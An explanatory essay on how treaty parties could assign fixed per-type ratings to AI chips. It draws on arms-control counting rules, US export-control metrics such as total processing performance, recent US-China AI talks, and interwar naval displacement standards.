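# Agreed per-type ratings for AI accelerators, modeled on arms-control counting rules

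## What a per-type rating is and what it replaces

A per-type rating is a fixed number that the parties to a treaty assign to every unit of one model of equipment, so that they can add up unlike items and cap the total. Negotiators have used such ratings for nuclear missiles, and something similar for warships. Governments could also use them in agreements to limit artificial intelligence. Training and running the largest AI systems takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and supporters of such agreements often propose limiting the chips because inspectors can count them. But the United States and China, the most likely parties, increasingly use different makes of chip, so a count means little until they agree how much one make is worth relative to another.

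### The sum

A *type*, in treaty language, is a class of items that the parties agree to treat as alike: one missile design, say, or one model of chip. The fixed number that goes with it is the *type rating*. If a party holds n₁ units of a type rated r₁, n₂ units of a type rated r₂ and so on, its total T has to satisfy

T = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + nₖrₖ ≤ C

where C is the cap.

Suppose the cap is 1,000,000 points and there are two chip models, Alpha with a rating of 10 and Beta with a rating of 6. Country X holds 60,000 Alphas and 50,000 Betas, which comes to 600,000 + 300,000 = 900,000 points. Country Y holds only Betas, 150,000 of them, which also comes to 900,000 points. The two countries are equal under the treaty, although Y owns 40,000 more chips. Each has 100,000 points left, enough for 10,000 more Alphas or 16,666 more Betas.

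To get that result, an inspector needs to know how many chips there are and which model each one is. The parties agree on the ratings separately, once for each model, so nobody has to test a chip in either country's data centres.

The alternative is to measure every item. For missiles, this means opening the front end of each one and counting the warheads inside. For chips, it would mean running a test program on each one, or reading a log of its work, in operating commercial data centers that hold enormous numbers of them. A rating avoids most of that intrusion and cost. It also protects secrets, which probably matters more to the parties than the money. Inspectors who open a missile can learn details of its design, and inspectors who see a chip's workload would learn a lot about the models a company is training. The performance of a chip type is much less sensitive, and makers often publish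 it in their data sheets.

The parties give up accuracy about individual units. A chip that sits in a crate, or runs at half speed because of poor cooling, adds as much to T as one that runs around the clock. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, similarly counted every deployed launcher as holding a missile. If a crew removed a land-based missile from its launcher but kept it at the base, the missile still counted as being inside until another one replaced it. A *counting rule* is a provision of this kind, which sets how an item counts toward a limit whatever its actual state.

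Errors about single units tend to cancel out. If some Betas perform at 5.5 and others at 6.5, the total for 150,000 of them will still be close to right. But the formula multiplies any error in the rating itself by the number of units held. If the typical Beta really performs at 7, Country X's true total is 950,000, still under the cap, while Country Y's is 1,050,000, which is over it even though no one has cheated. Y also has a reason to keep buying Betas and to resist any correction. Responsibility for accuracy therefore shifts entirely from the inspectors to the people who set the ratings.

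### Three treaties, three ways of counting

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in July 1991. It took effect in December 1994, with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in the Soviet Union's place, and expired in December 2009. The text in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* gave each side seven years to come down to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and to 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them. *Attribution* means assigning a number of warheads to every missile or bomber of a type. The negotiators wrote the numbers for existing missile types into a memorandum, and each missile counted for its type's number even if it carried fewer. Under the 1,600 cap, each missile and its launcher counted together as one unit, as did each bomber. Each side had to meet both this plain count and the limit on attributed warheads, and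 a side that filled both caps would average 3.75 attributed warheads per missile or bomber. The treaty also capped the combined throw-weight (roughly, the payload) of each side's missiles at 3,600 metric tons. New START, the successor that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, dropped attribution for missiles and counted the warheads actually aboard, and it expired in February 2026.

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It took effect in August 1923 and lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice. The text, in the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), caps the total replacement tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000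 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers had separate totals, and no capital ship built or bought under the treaty could exceed 35,000 tons. For all these limits, tonnage meant standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel. The treaty counted individual ships, and it lists by name the ships each power could keep, with a tonnage for each. Sister ships often have the same figure, so parts of the list already look like a table of types. For example, five British battleships, from *Royal Sovereign* to *Ramillies*, are each listed at 25,750 tons.

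Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990. The preamble to the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) lists the original ceilings for the area between the Atlantic and the Urals as 40,000 battle tanks, 40,000 artillery pieces, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles, 4,000 attack helicopters and 13,600 combat aircraft. Each item counted as one regardless of age, and its type determined only which category it counted toward. The counting rule in the 1999 revision also exempts some equipment, such as tanks still in manufacture, tanks used only for research and development, museum pieces, and equipment that crosses the area in seven days or less. Thirty states negotiated that revision, but it never took effect. Russia left the original treaty in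 November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended their participation.

The CFE parties set every r in the sum to 1 and kept five separate totals, so no party could give up tanks to hold more helicopters. The Washington powers gave each ship its own r, so every n was 1. START's negotiators fixed r once for each missile type, so a party's total then depended only on n, the number of missiles it had of each type.

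The Washington method is poorly suited to AI chips, if only because there are so many of them. The American list of 1922 had eighteen ships, while a single large AI data centre can hold hundreds of thousands of chips, most of them from a handful of models. The CFE method can easily be used for large numbers, but it works only if the parties accept counting a strong item and a weak one in the same category as equal.

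### Why chips do not count one for one

An *accelerator* is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers together and adding up the results. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, is the usual reference point, though Nvidia has since released faster chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C is one of its main Chinese counterparts.

The headline figure for an accelerator is its throughput in operations per second, which depends on the number format. A 16-bit number takes up twice the space of an 8-bit number and can express finer differences. A chip that supports both typically performs about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and about 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 trillion as a 16-bit figure, because the chip can skip zeros,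 and its nominal speed doubles if engineers arrange a model's numbers so that half of them are zeros in a set pattern. *Dense throughput* is the figure without that doubling.

Memory also matters, and for some work it matters more than throughput. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.35 trillion bytes of it per second. A language model with 40 billion parameters (the numbers fixed by training) at 16 bits each would just fill that memory. To produce the next fragment of a word for one user, the chip has to read every parameter once, which takes about 24 milliseconds. It also has to perform roughly 80 billion operations, but at full speed these take less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the arithmetic circuits are idle nearly all of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users from a single read, but a chip with faster memory still has an advantage here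 that its throughput figure does not reflect.

Outside estimates put the 910C's dense 16-bit throughput about a fifth below the H100's. If a treaty counted the two chips equally, the side with H100s would have about a quarter more throughput per declared chip. The 910C has more memory, which narrows the gap for some uses. It also has two processor dies in one package, so the parties could dispute whether it is one chip or two. The side that owned the 910Cs would presumably want each package to count once.

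A treaty between the United States and China would face this problem immediately. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, expects Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon to take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). It expects the share of Nvidia, AMD and other foreign makers to fall from 34 percent to 21 percent.

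The closest existing thing to a type rating for chips is *total processing performance*, or TPP, which the US government uses in its export controls to decide which models need a licence. TPP is a chip's dense throughput in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the operation, in whichever format gives the highest product. For the H100 at 16 bits:

989 × 16 = 15,824

At 8 bits the product is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, the same apart from rounding. This is why the bit length is in the formula. Halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, the two changes cancel, and a maker gains nothing by quoting its chip in a shorter format. (A chip whose speed more than doubles at the shorter length does get a higher TPP.)

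If TPP served as the type rating, a party with 100,000 H100s would have an *aggregate TPP* of about 1.58 billion counted against its cap. The TPP formula does not include memory, so two chips with the same TPP would count the same even if one could serve far more users. A party that mainly wanted to run models rather than train them would have reason to buy the chip with better memory.

### No treaty yet

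No treaty caps AI chips. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but about other things.

Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first round of the AI dialogue in New York in September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the round came under the two countries' existing trade consultation mechanism. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The next round of the dialogue was set for November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese wording. The White House announced the same two steps but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Stan pointed out in *US and China agree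 a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House fact sheet does not specify what would count as an incident.

The United States would not negotiate over its export controls on chips. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the American side had taken "off the table" all export controls that are national security issues, and that the controls had not come up in the AI talks either, The Korea Times reported. Most of the restrictions remained in place. In May 2024, by contrast, Chinese officials at talks in Geneva had tied progress on AI safety to the removal of the controls, according to former Biden administration officials.

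A treaty cap would limit the holdings of both sides, unlike export controls, which limit what a rival can buy. The Trump administration has shown no interest in limiting U.S. holdings. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and said of sharing with China that he was "not looking to open it up". The second remark matters for ratings because even a count of chips by model requires each side to disclose something to the other.

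The agenda grew slightly in November. Before the leaders' next meeting, Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It is hard to know how much effect this agreement will have. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported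 that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

On 16 November, two days before the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten chip controls by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, including chips they rent in overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the measure as an interim rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote. Nvidia's H200, which is similar to the H100 but has more memory, remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, and Bessent said they were ordering few.

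According to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue gets under way"), the two sides confirmed the November round of the dialogue for the 27th. No other outlet seems to have given that date, and no account of the round's outcome has come to light. Proposals for what to discuss next have not centred on hardware. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next"), suggested discussing developers' duties before they release a system, which requires no chip ratings.

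Xi and Trump expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

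## How US export controls already rate AI chips by model

On its own, the United States already does much of what a rating table would require. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has exporters calculate each chip model's total processing performance (TPP) from its published design, so every H100 gets the same figure.

Until January 2025, BIS used a model's TPP only to determine whether it was above the threshold that required a licence for China. The number of chips made no difference. BIS then began to write rules that add up the TPP of many chips and limit the total, which is much closer to what a treaty would do.

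### From the data sheet to a classification

The US control list gives each kind of product an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. BIS created ECCN 3A090 for AI chips in October 2022 and rewrote it a year later. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the calculation.

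An exporter first works out the chip's TPP. The regulations tell it to start from the highest speed that the maker claims in a manual or brochure, which gives the H100 its 15,824 at 16 bits. Next the exporter divides TPP by the area of the chip in square millimetres, which gives its *performance density*. Only logic dies with modern, three-dimensional transistors count toward the area, so a maker cannot lower the density by attaching a slab of cheap older silicon. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres and has a density of about 19.4. The exporter then compares the two figures with the thresholds of October 2023:

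| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

The density test is there because buyers can combine chips. Nine or ten small chips with a TPP of 1,700 each would roughly match the TPP of one H100, yet each is far below the 4,800 threshold. If such a chip measures 100 square millimetres, its density is 17, and it falls under 3A090.a as the H100 does.

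*Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (Mondaq, 2023) places chips under 3A090.b in a "gray zone". Exporters had to notify BIS before selling them to China, and BIS then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, so two chips with identical figures can be treated differently because of how their makers sell them.

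The exporter usually does all this alone and bears the penalty for a mistake. If it is unsure, it can ask BIS for an official classification, normally through BIS's online filing system, and BIS is supposed to answer within 14 days. A company that disagrees with the answer has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. It cannot use that appeal to challenge the thresholds.

An older formula in the same regulations, Adjusted Peak Performance, weights processors by type. It applies to whole computers and starts from the number of 64-bit operations each processor can perform per second, a measure that suits weather models and weapons simulations better than AI. The exporter multiplies that rate by 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for any other type, then adds up the results. Two machines that each perform 100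 trillion operations per second can therefore be rated at 90 and 30. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed on this formula in 2005. The group now has 42 member states, including Russia but not China. Governments have thus agreed on weights for types of processor before, but they have used them only to decide what needs a licence, never to cap what a country owns.

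### Chips built to fit the thresholds

Chip designers can see from a published threshold exactly how much performance they need to remove to stay below it. The 2022 version of 3A090 applied only to chips with both a processing figure of 4,800 or more and a data link to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first figure, at 4,992, and just met the second. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later slowed the H100's link as well and called the result the H800. The A800 and H800 kept their full speed for the 16-bit arithmetic used in AI training.

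BIS responded in October 2023 by dropping link speed from the test and adding performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which used the H100's large die with many of its arithmetic units disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 were below the nearest thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2, so neither paragraph of 3A090 covered it. Nvidia also made a version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of roughly 4,700, compared with about 5,300 for the standard 4090.

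For the H20, Nvidia had reduced only the specifications used in the formula. The chip has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read 4 trillion bytes per second from it, both more than the H100's figures. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all, citing its memory and link bandwidth. The government relented that July.

A treaty total has no such cutoff, since a chip with slightly lower TPP counts slightly less. But the H20 would be a problem for a treaty too. If TPP were the type rating, a party could replace each H100 it was allowed with 6.7 H20s without breaking the treaty. Together, the H20s would have about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and eight times its memory bandwidth, making them far better at serving language models to users.

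The formal test now includes memory bandwidth. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, launched in 2024, has a TPP of 20,919, within half a percent of the limit, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit existing products.

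The terms also limit quantity. According to the text in the Federal Register, an exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped of the same product to customers in the United States. This limit needs no rating because it compares H200s only with H200s, but the amount allowed to China stops growing once American buyers move on to newer models. BIS also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to verify the chips' performance before export. BIS usually relies on the manufacturer's published specifications, but it made an exception for the most powerful chips it was prepared to let China have.

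### Chips without a figure

Applying a threshold requires knowing a chip's TPP, but the foundry that makes the chip often does not know it. A foundry makes dies from a design company's layout, and another company may then package them together with memory. In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights found a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Another Chinese design company had apparently placed the order.

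BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has, since January 2025, required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip, roughly anything made on a 16-nanometre or newer process, belongs under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The presumption holds until someone supplies specified evidence against it.

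The foundry can base some of that evidence on the designer, by showing that BIS has put the company on a list of approved designers or that the company meets the criteria for an "authorized" one, as BIS (2026) noted when it amended the rule in April. The foundry, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, can also attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit that rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The H100 has 80 billion. Whichever company attests estimates the number from the area of the dies and the transistor density of the manufacturing process, so again nobody has to run the chip.

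In November 2026 BIS decided that the second kind of evidence, an attestation about the chip, was no longer enough for many designers. A designer located in China or any of a long list of other countries, or whose ultimate parent is located there, must now generally be approved or authorized itself (National Law Review, 2026). The list includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points for smuggled chips. Designers headquartered outside Taiwan and a set of allied countries cannot become "authorized" at all, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These include Israeli companies, which face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* ("US closes the 'fast track' for AI chips through Southeast Asia; fears for Korean foundries and packagers") (이, 2026) reported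 that the change would affect Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies. According to the same report, its purpose was to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries.

A treaty would need a default for new models, and the 2025 version is a reasonable starting point. If an undeclared chip counts at the highest rating until its owner supplies data, the owner has a strong reason to supply it. The 2026 version would be much harder to agree on, because a designer on the wrong list cannot rebut the presumption with any fact about the chip, even if the chip has only 5 billion transistors.

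BIS has also classified chips whose maker gave it no data. In guidance issued on 13 May 2025, it named three Huawei models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS presumed that they met the 3A090 thresholds and that Huawei had designed or produced them in breach of US controls, so anyone who bought or used one without authorisation risked penalties. BIS only had to place the chips above a threshold, but a treaty would have to specify how far above, and a 20 percent error in the 910C's figure would then matter a great deal. The guidance made an allowance for people who obtained an Ascend solely for technical analysis, including destructive testing, which was presumably one way American officials expected to learn more about the chips.

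### Adding up the points

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came closer than any other US rule to the treaty formula. BIS published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule put 18 allies in a top tier with few limits and kept the existing restrictions on China, Russia and the other countries under US arms embargoes. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, every other country got an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and could double it by making certain commitments to the US government.

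The allocation worked as a cap on the sum of the chips' ratings. A country could use it up with 49,899 H100s, 21,944 of Nvidia's newer B200s (rated at 36,000 each), 14,629 B300s (rated at 54,000 each), or any mixture. The B300's rating shows a weakness in the formula. The chip performs dense 8-bit and 16-bit operations about as fast as the B200, but its TPP is 50 percent higher because Nvidia sped up its 4-bit arithmetic and TPP uses whichever format gives the highest rating. A country that wanted to train models at 16 bits would have used 50 percent more of its allocation on each B300 than on each B200, and gained almost nothing for that purpose except memory.

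According to a National Law Review article from the time, BIS kept running totals by requiring applicants to document the actual volume of each sale, and exporters could check whether a country had used up its allocation. Under the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, an export's total is the sum of the TPP of every integrated circuit in it.

Exporters could ship a customer up to 26,900,000 TPP per year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The official notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* describes this amount as well below what training the most advanced models requires. A company could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries, because BIS defined the customer as the ultimate parent. Exporters also had to give notice of any single shipment of at least 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s.

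The regulations also limited where large cloud companies could put their chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that companies with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. The regulations measured the remaining 25 percent in aggregate TPP, according to CustomsMobile, so a company could not meet the limit by keeping many old chips at home and sending a few new ones abroad.

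Chip makers strongly opposed the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that the quotas covered a vast array of mainstream products, regardless of what the customer meant to do with them or how few it was putting together (SIA 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so the allocations were never tested in practice. Unlike a treaty cap, they limited exports over a period and did not count what a country already owned or made for itself.

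The November rule on remote access, which rescinded them, applies the same arithmetic to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS calculates the aggregate across the advanced chips and the equipment that contains them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

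National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The first line uses the H100's 8-bit figure. With the 16-bit figure of 15,824, it would take 759 chips, so rounding on a data sheet can change a limit by one chip.

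The threshold is low, at less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import each year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s in 95 servers draw only about 1 megawatt.

BIS counts "linked" data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit simply by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked sites as those with network connections that let them share resources and balance work as one system. If the Chinese customer arrives after the chips do, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whoever then holds the chips needs a licence. The rule does not cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them.

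BIS's total therefore depends on who is using the chips as well as how many there are of each model. A supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them, and if the data centre will not say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Computing power used only to recommend products or posts to shoppers and social media users does not need a licence, provided that someone files a report. The formula does not include how long a customer has the chips. TPP measures speed, so on a plain reading a customer who has 758 H100s for a week reaches the same figure as one who has them all year.

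### A rating that one side sets

BIS can change its ratings and thresholds whenever it wants. It issued most of these rules as interim final rules, which can take effect without first taking comments on a draft. In 2023 it defended this practice by pointing out that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given buyers in China time to stockpile. That is a good reason for a measure against a rival, but in a treaty the ratings are part of what each party has agreed to. If one party could revise them alone, it could put the other over the cap by changing a definition.

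BIS has changed its account of what the old rules meant. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the bureau advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. In November 2026 it stated that a provision dating from 2023 had always required a licence where a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight notes that BIS told companies in breach to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". WilmerHale doubt that the bureau has clear authority for all of the new rule, because it had backed a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, which Congress has not passed. If one party to a treaty reinterpreted a counting rule in this way, the other could find that it had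 been in violation for years.

BIS can also penalise an American company for a false statement about a chip, but it has no such power over Huawei. Companies that want to sell chips have a reason not to understate their performance, but a treaty cap would create a reason to do so. A low figure for the Ascend 910C would let China own more of them, so the United States would want evidence beyond Huawei's own figures. China would have the same concern about Nvidia, which could sell more chips to American customers if each one counted for less towards the cap.

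US export controls provide no neutral forum for disputes. A company that thinks BIS has misclassified its chip appeals to the official in charge of BIS. Treaty parties usually set up a standing consultative commission, where both sides settle questions of counting and compliance. China had no such body to turn to when BIS named the Ascend chips in May 2025. Its Commerce Ministry responded eight days later by warning that anyone who carried out the American measures might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions.

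## Fixing the condition in which an item is rated: standard displacement

BIS starts its formula from the top speed a maker advertises, so the maker also chooses the conditions in which the chip reaches that speed. Treaty parties would themselves have to agree on those conditions. The naval powers had the same problem in 1921, because a warship's weight depends heavily on what is aboard.

### One ship, several weights

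A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water, so naval architects find its weight, or *displacement*, from how deep the hull sits. This weight can change by thousands of tons in a single voyage. The Italian cruiser *Gorizia* weighed 14,330 tons fully loaded but 11,712 without fuel and spare boiler water.

Before 1922 each navy defined normal load in its own way, typically with only part of the fuel aboard and sometimes only part of the ammunition and stores. So the published tonnages of two navies were not strictly comparable. This did little harm until governments wanted to add up the tonnages and compare them with a limit.

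The most obvious common standard was to measure each ship with an agreed fraction of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions aboard. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the American delegates objected. American warships had to be able to cross the Pacific, 5,000 miles or more from the West Coast according to Weapons and Warfare, while Italy's could stay in the Mediterranean. Suppose two navies each build a 10,000-ton cruiser, and one needs 2,400 tons of fuel while the other needs 1,200. If fuel counts, the first navy has 7,600 tons left for hull, engines, guns and armour, and the second has 8,800. If fuel does not count, both have 10,000.

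The Evening Post's *Technical Problems* (1922) reported that the conference's naval experts had agreed on a standard ton by 4 January 1922. The treaty defines *standard displacement* as the weight of a completed ship, ready for sea, with a full crew and everything it would carry in war, including ammunition, provisions and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for its boilers). A ton is 2,240 pounds.

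Excluding fuel therefore favored the United States most, though it did not fully remove its disadvantage. Naval Gazing notes that the American ship would still be somewhat weaker than the Italian one, presumably because bigger fuel tanks need a bigger hull, and the hull's weight counted toward standard displacement.

No ship sailed in the standard condition, because that condition excluded fuel. Nobody could get the figure just by looking at a ship's waterline. The owner had to calculate it, mostly from numbers that only the owner held, either by working out the ship's weight on a given day and subtracting the fuel and reserve water, or by adding up the weights of its parts from the shipyard's records.

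The definition also left some quantities unspecified. In January 1931 Commander Bellairs, a member of Parliament, asked the Admiralty how many rounds per gun, how many days of provisions, and what weight for each sailor the standard condition included. The Admiralty answered that the Royal Navy allowed its usual number of rounds, enough provisions for the intended service, and 320 pounds per man with his belongings (Hansard, 1931). The Admiralty did not know what other navies allowed.

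Some of these gaps hardly mattered. A cruiser's crew of 841 weighs 120 tons at 320 pounds each, and a navy that allowed only 200 pounds each would save 45 tons. Ammunition mattered more, because a battleship with nine 16-inch guns and 100 rounds for each carries roughly 1,000 tons of it. A commenter on Naval Gazing claims, without a source, that the US Navy relabelled half the ammunition storage in one cruiser class as "emergency reserves".

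### Old ships and metric tons

The new definition applied only to ships completed after the treaty. Under the text in Foreign Relations of the United States, ships already completed kept their ratings under their own country's system, except that the treaty converted metric tons to tons of 2,240 pounds. France's 221,170 metric tons of retained ships therefore counted as about 217,700 treaty tons.

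Both scales stayed in use for years. In 1929 Sir Cyril Cobb, another member of Parliament, suggested using the new scale for every ship in the official Navy List, which he said would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of pre-war ships in all navies. The Admiralty replied that the method could be applied to any type of ship, but that the treaty let the old ships keep their ratings (Hansard, 1929). The Navy List therefore gave standard displacement only for ships completed since the treaty.

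This did little damage because the cap applied to replacement tonnage, not to the old ships that the treaty listed by name. After exchanging old ships for new ones as the treaty permitted, the British Empire would have had 558,950 tons of capital ships and the United States 525,850. Both totals exceeded the cap of 525,000 tons without violating the treaty.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 needed a stricter rule because it set total tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and those fleets mixed old ships with new. Article 6, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, rates every combatant vessel in the standard condition, with no exception for ships already completed.

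The same article defined standard displacement separately for submarines. A submarine takes in water to dive, so its displacement is different on the surface and underwater, and the negotiators chose the surface figure. They excluded water in the parts of the hull that flood freely, along with fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water. This left drinking water out of a submarine's rating, although it counted toward a destroyer's.

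The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty in 1936, which kept both definitions almost word for word. Japan had left the conference, and Italy joined only in December 1938, according to Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938). The main change was in what the parties had to tell each other. Under the Washington Treaty, they had to give details only of new capital ships and aircraft carriers, as the Prime Minister told Parliament in Hansard (1924). From 1930 they also had to report each new cruiser, destroyer and submarine within a month of starting it, and again within a month of completing it. The 1936 text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, required the details at least four months before construction began. If the owner made an important change to the design before construction began, it had to wait another four months.

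None of the three treaties gave a party the right to board another's ship and measure it.

### Ships heavier than their papers

| Ship or class | Declared standard tons | Actual standard tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gorizia* (Italy, 1931) | 10,000 | 11,712 | 17% |
| *Mogami* class (Japan, from 1935) | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 29% |
| *Lexington* class (United States, 1927) | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |

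*Gorizia* was one of four *Zara*-class heavy cruisers, each more than 1,300 tons over the 10,000-ton limit. The Washington Treaty classed any new warship above 10,000 tons, other than an aircraft carrier, as a capital ship. If Italy had declared the cruisers' true displacement, it would have had to count them against the 175,000 tons it was allowed for battleships and other capital ships.

Britain found out by luck, after an explosion of aviation fuel damaged *Gorizia* near Tangier in August 1936 and she went to the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs. Once she was in dock, British staff could work out her real weight. Britain does not seem to have made a formal complaint.

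Japan chose the *Mogami* figure to fit its quota. According to Navypedia, Japan could still build 50,955 tons of cruisers before the end of 1936, and the naval staff decided that the best use of this was four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, a total of 50,900 tons. At their true weight, the first four ships would have used about 44,000 tons, leaving too little for another.

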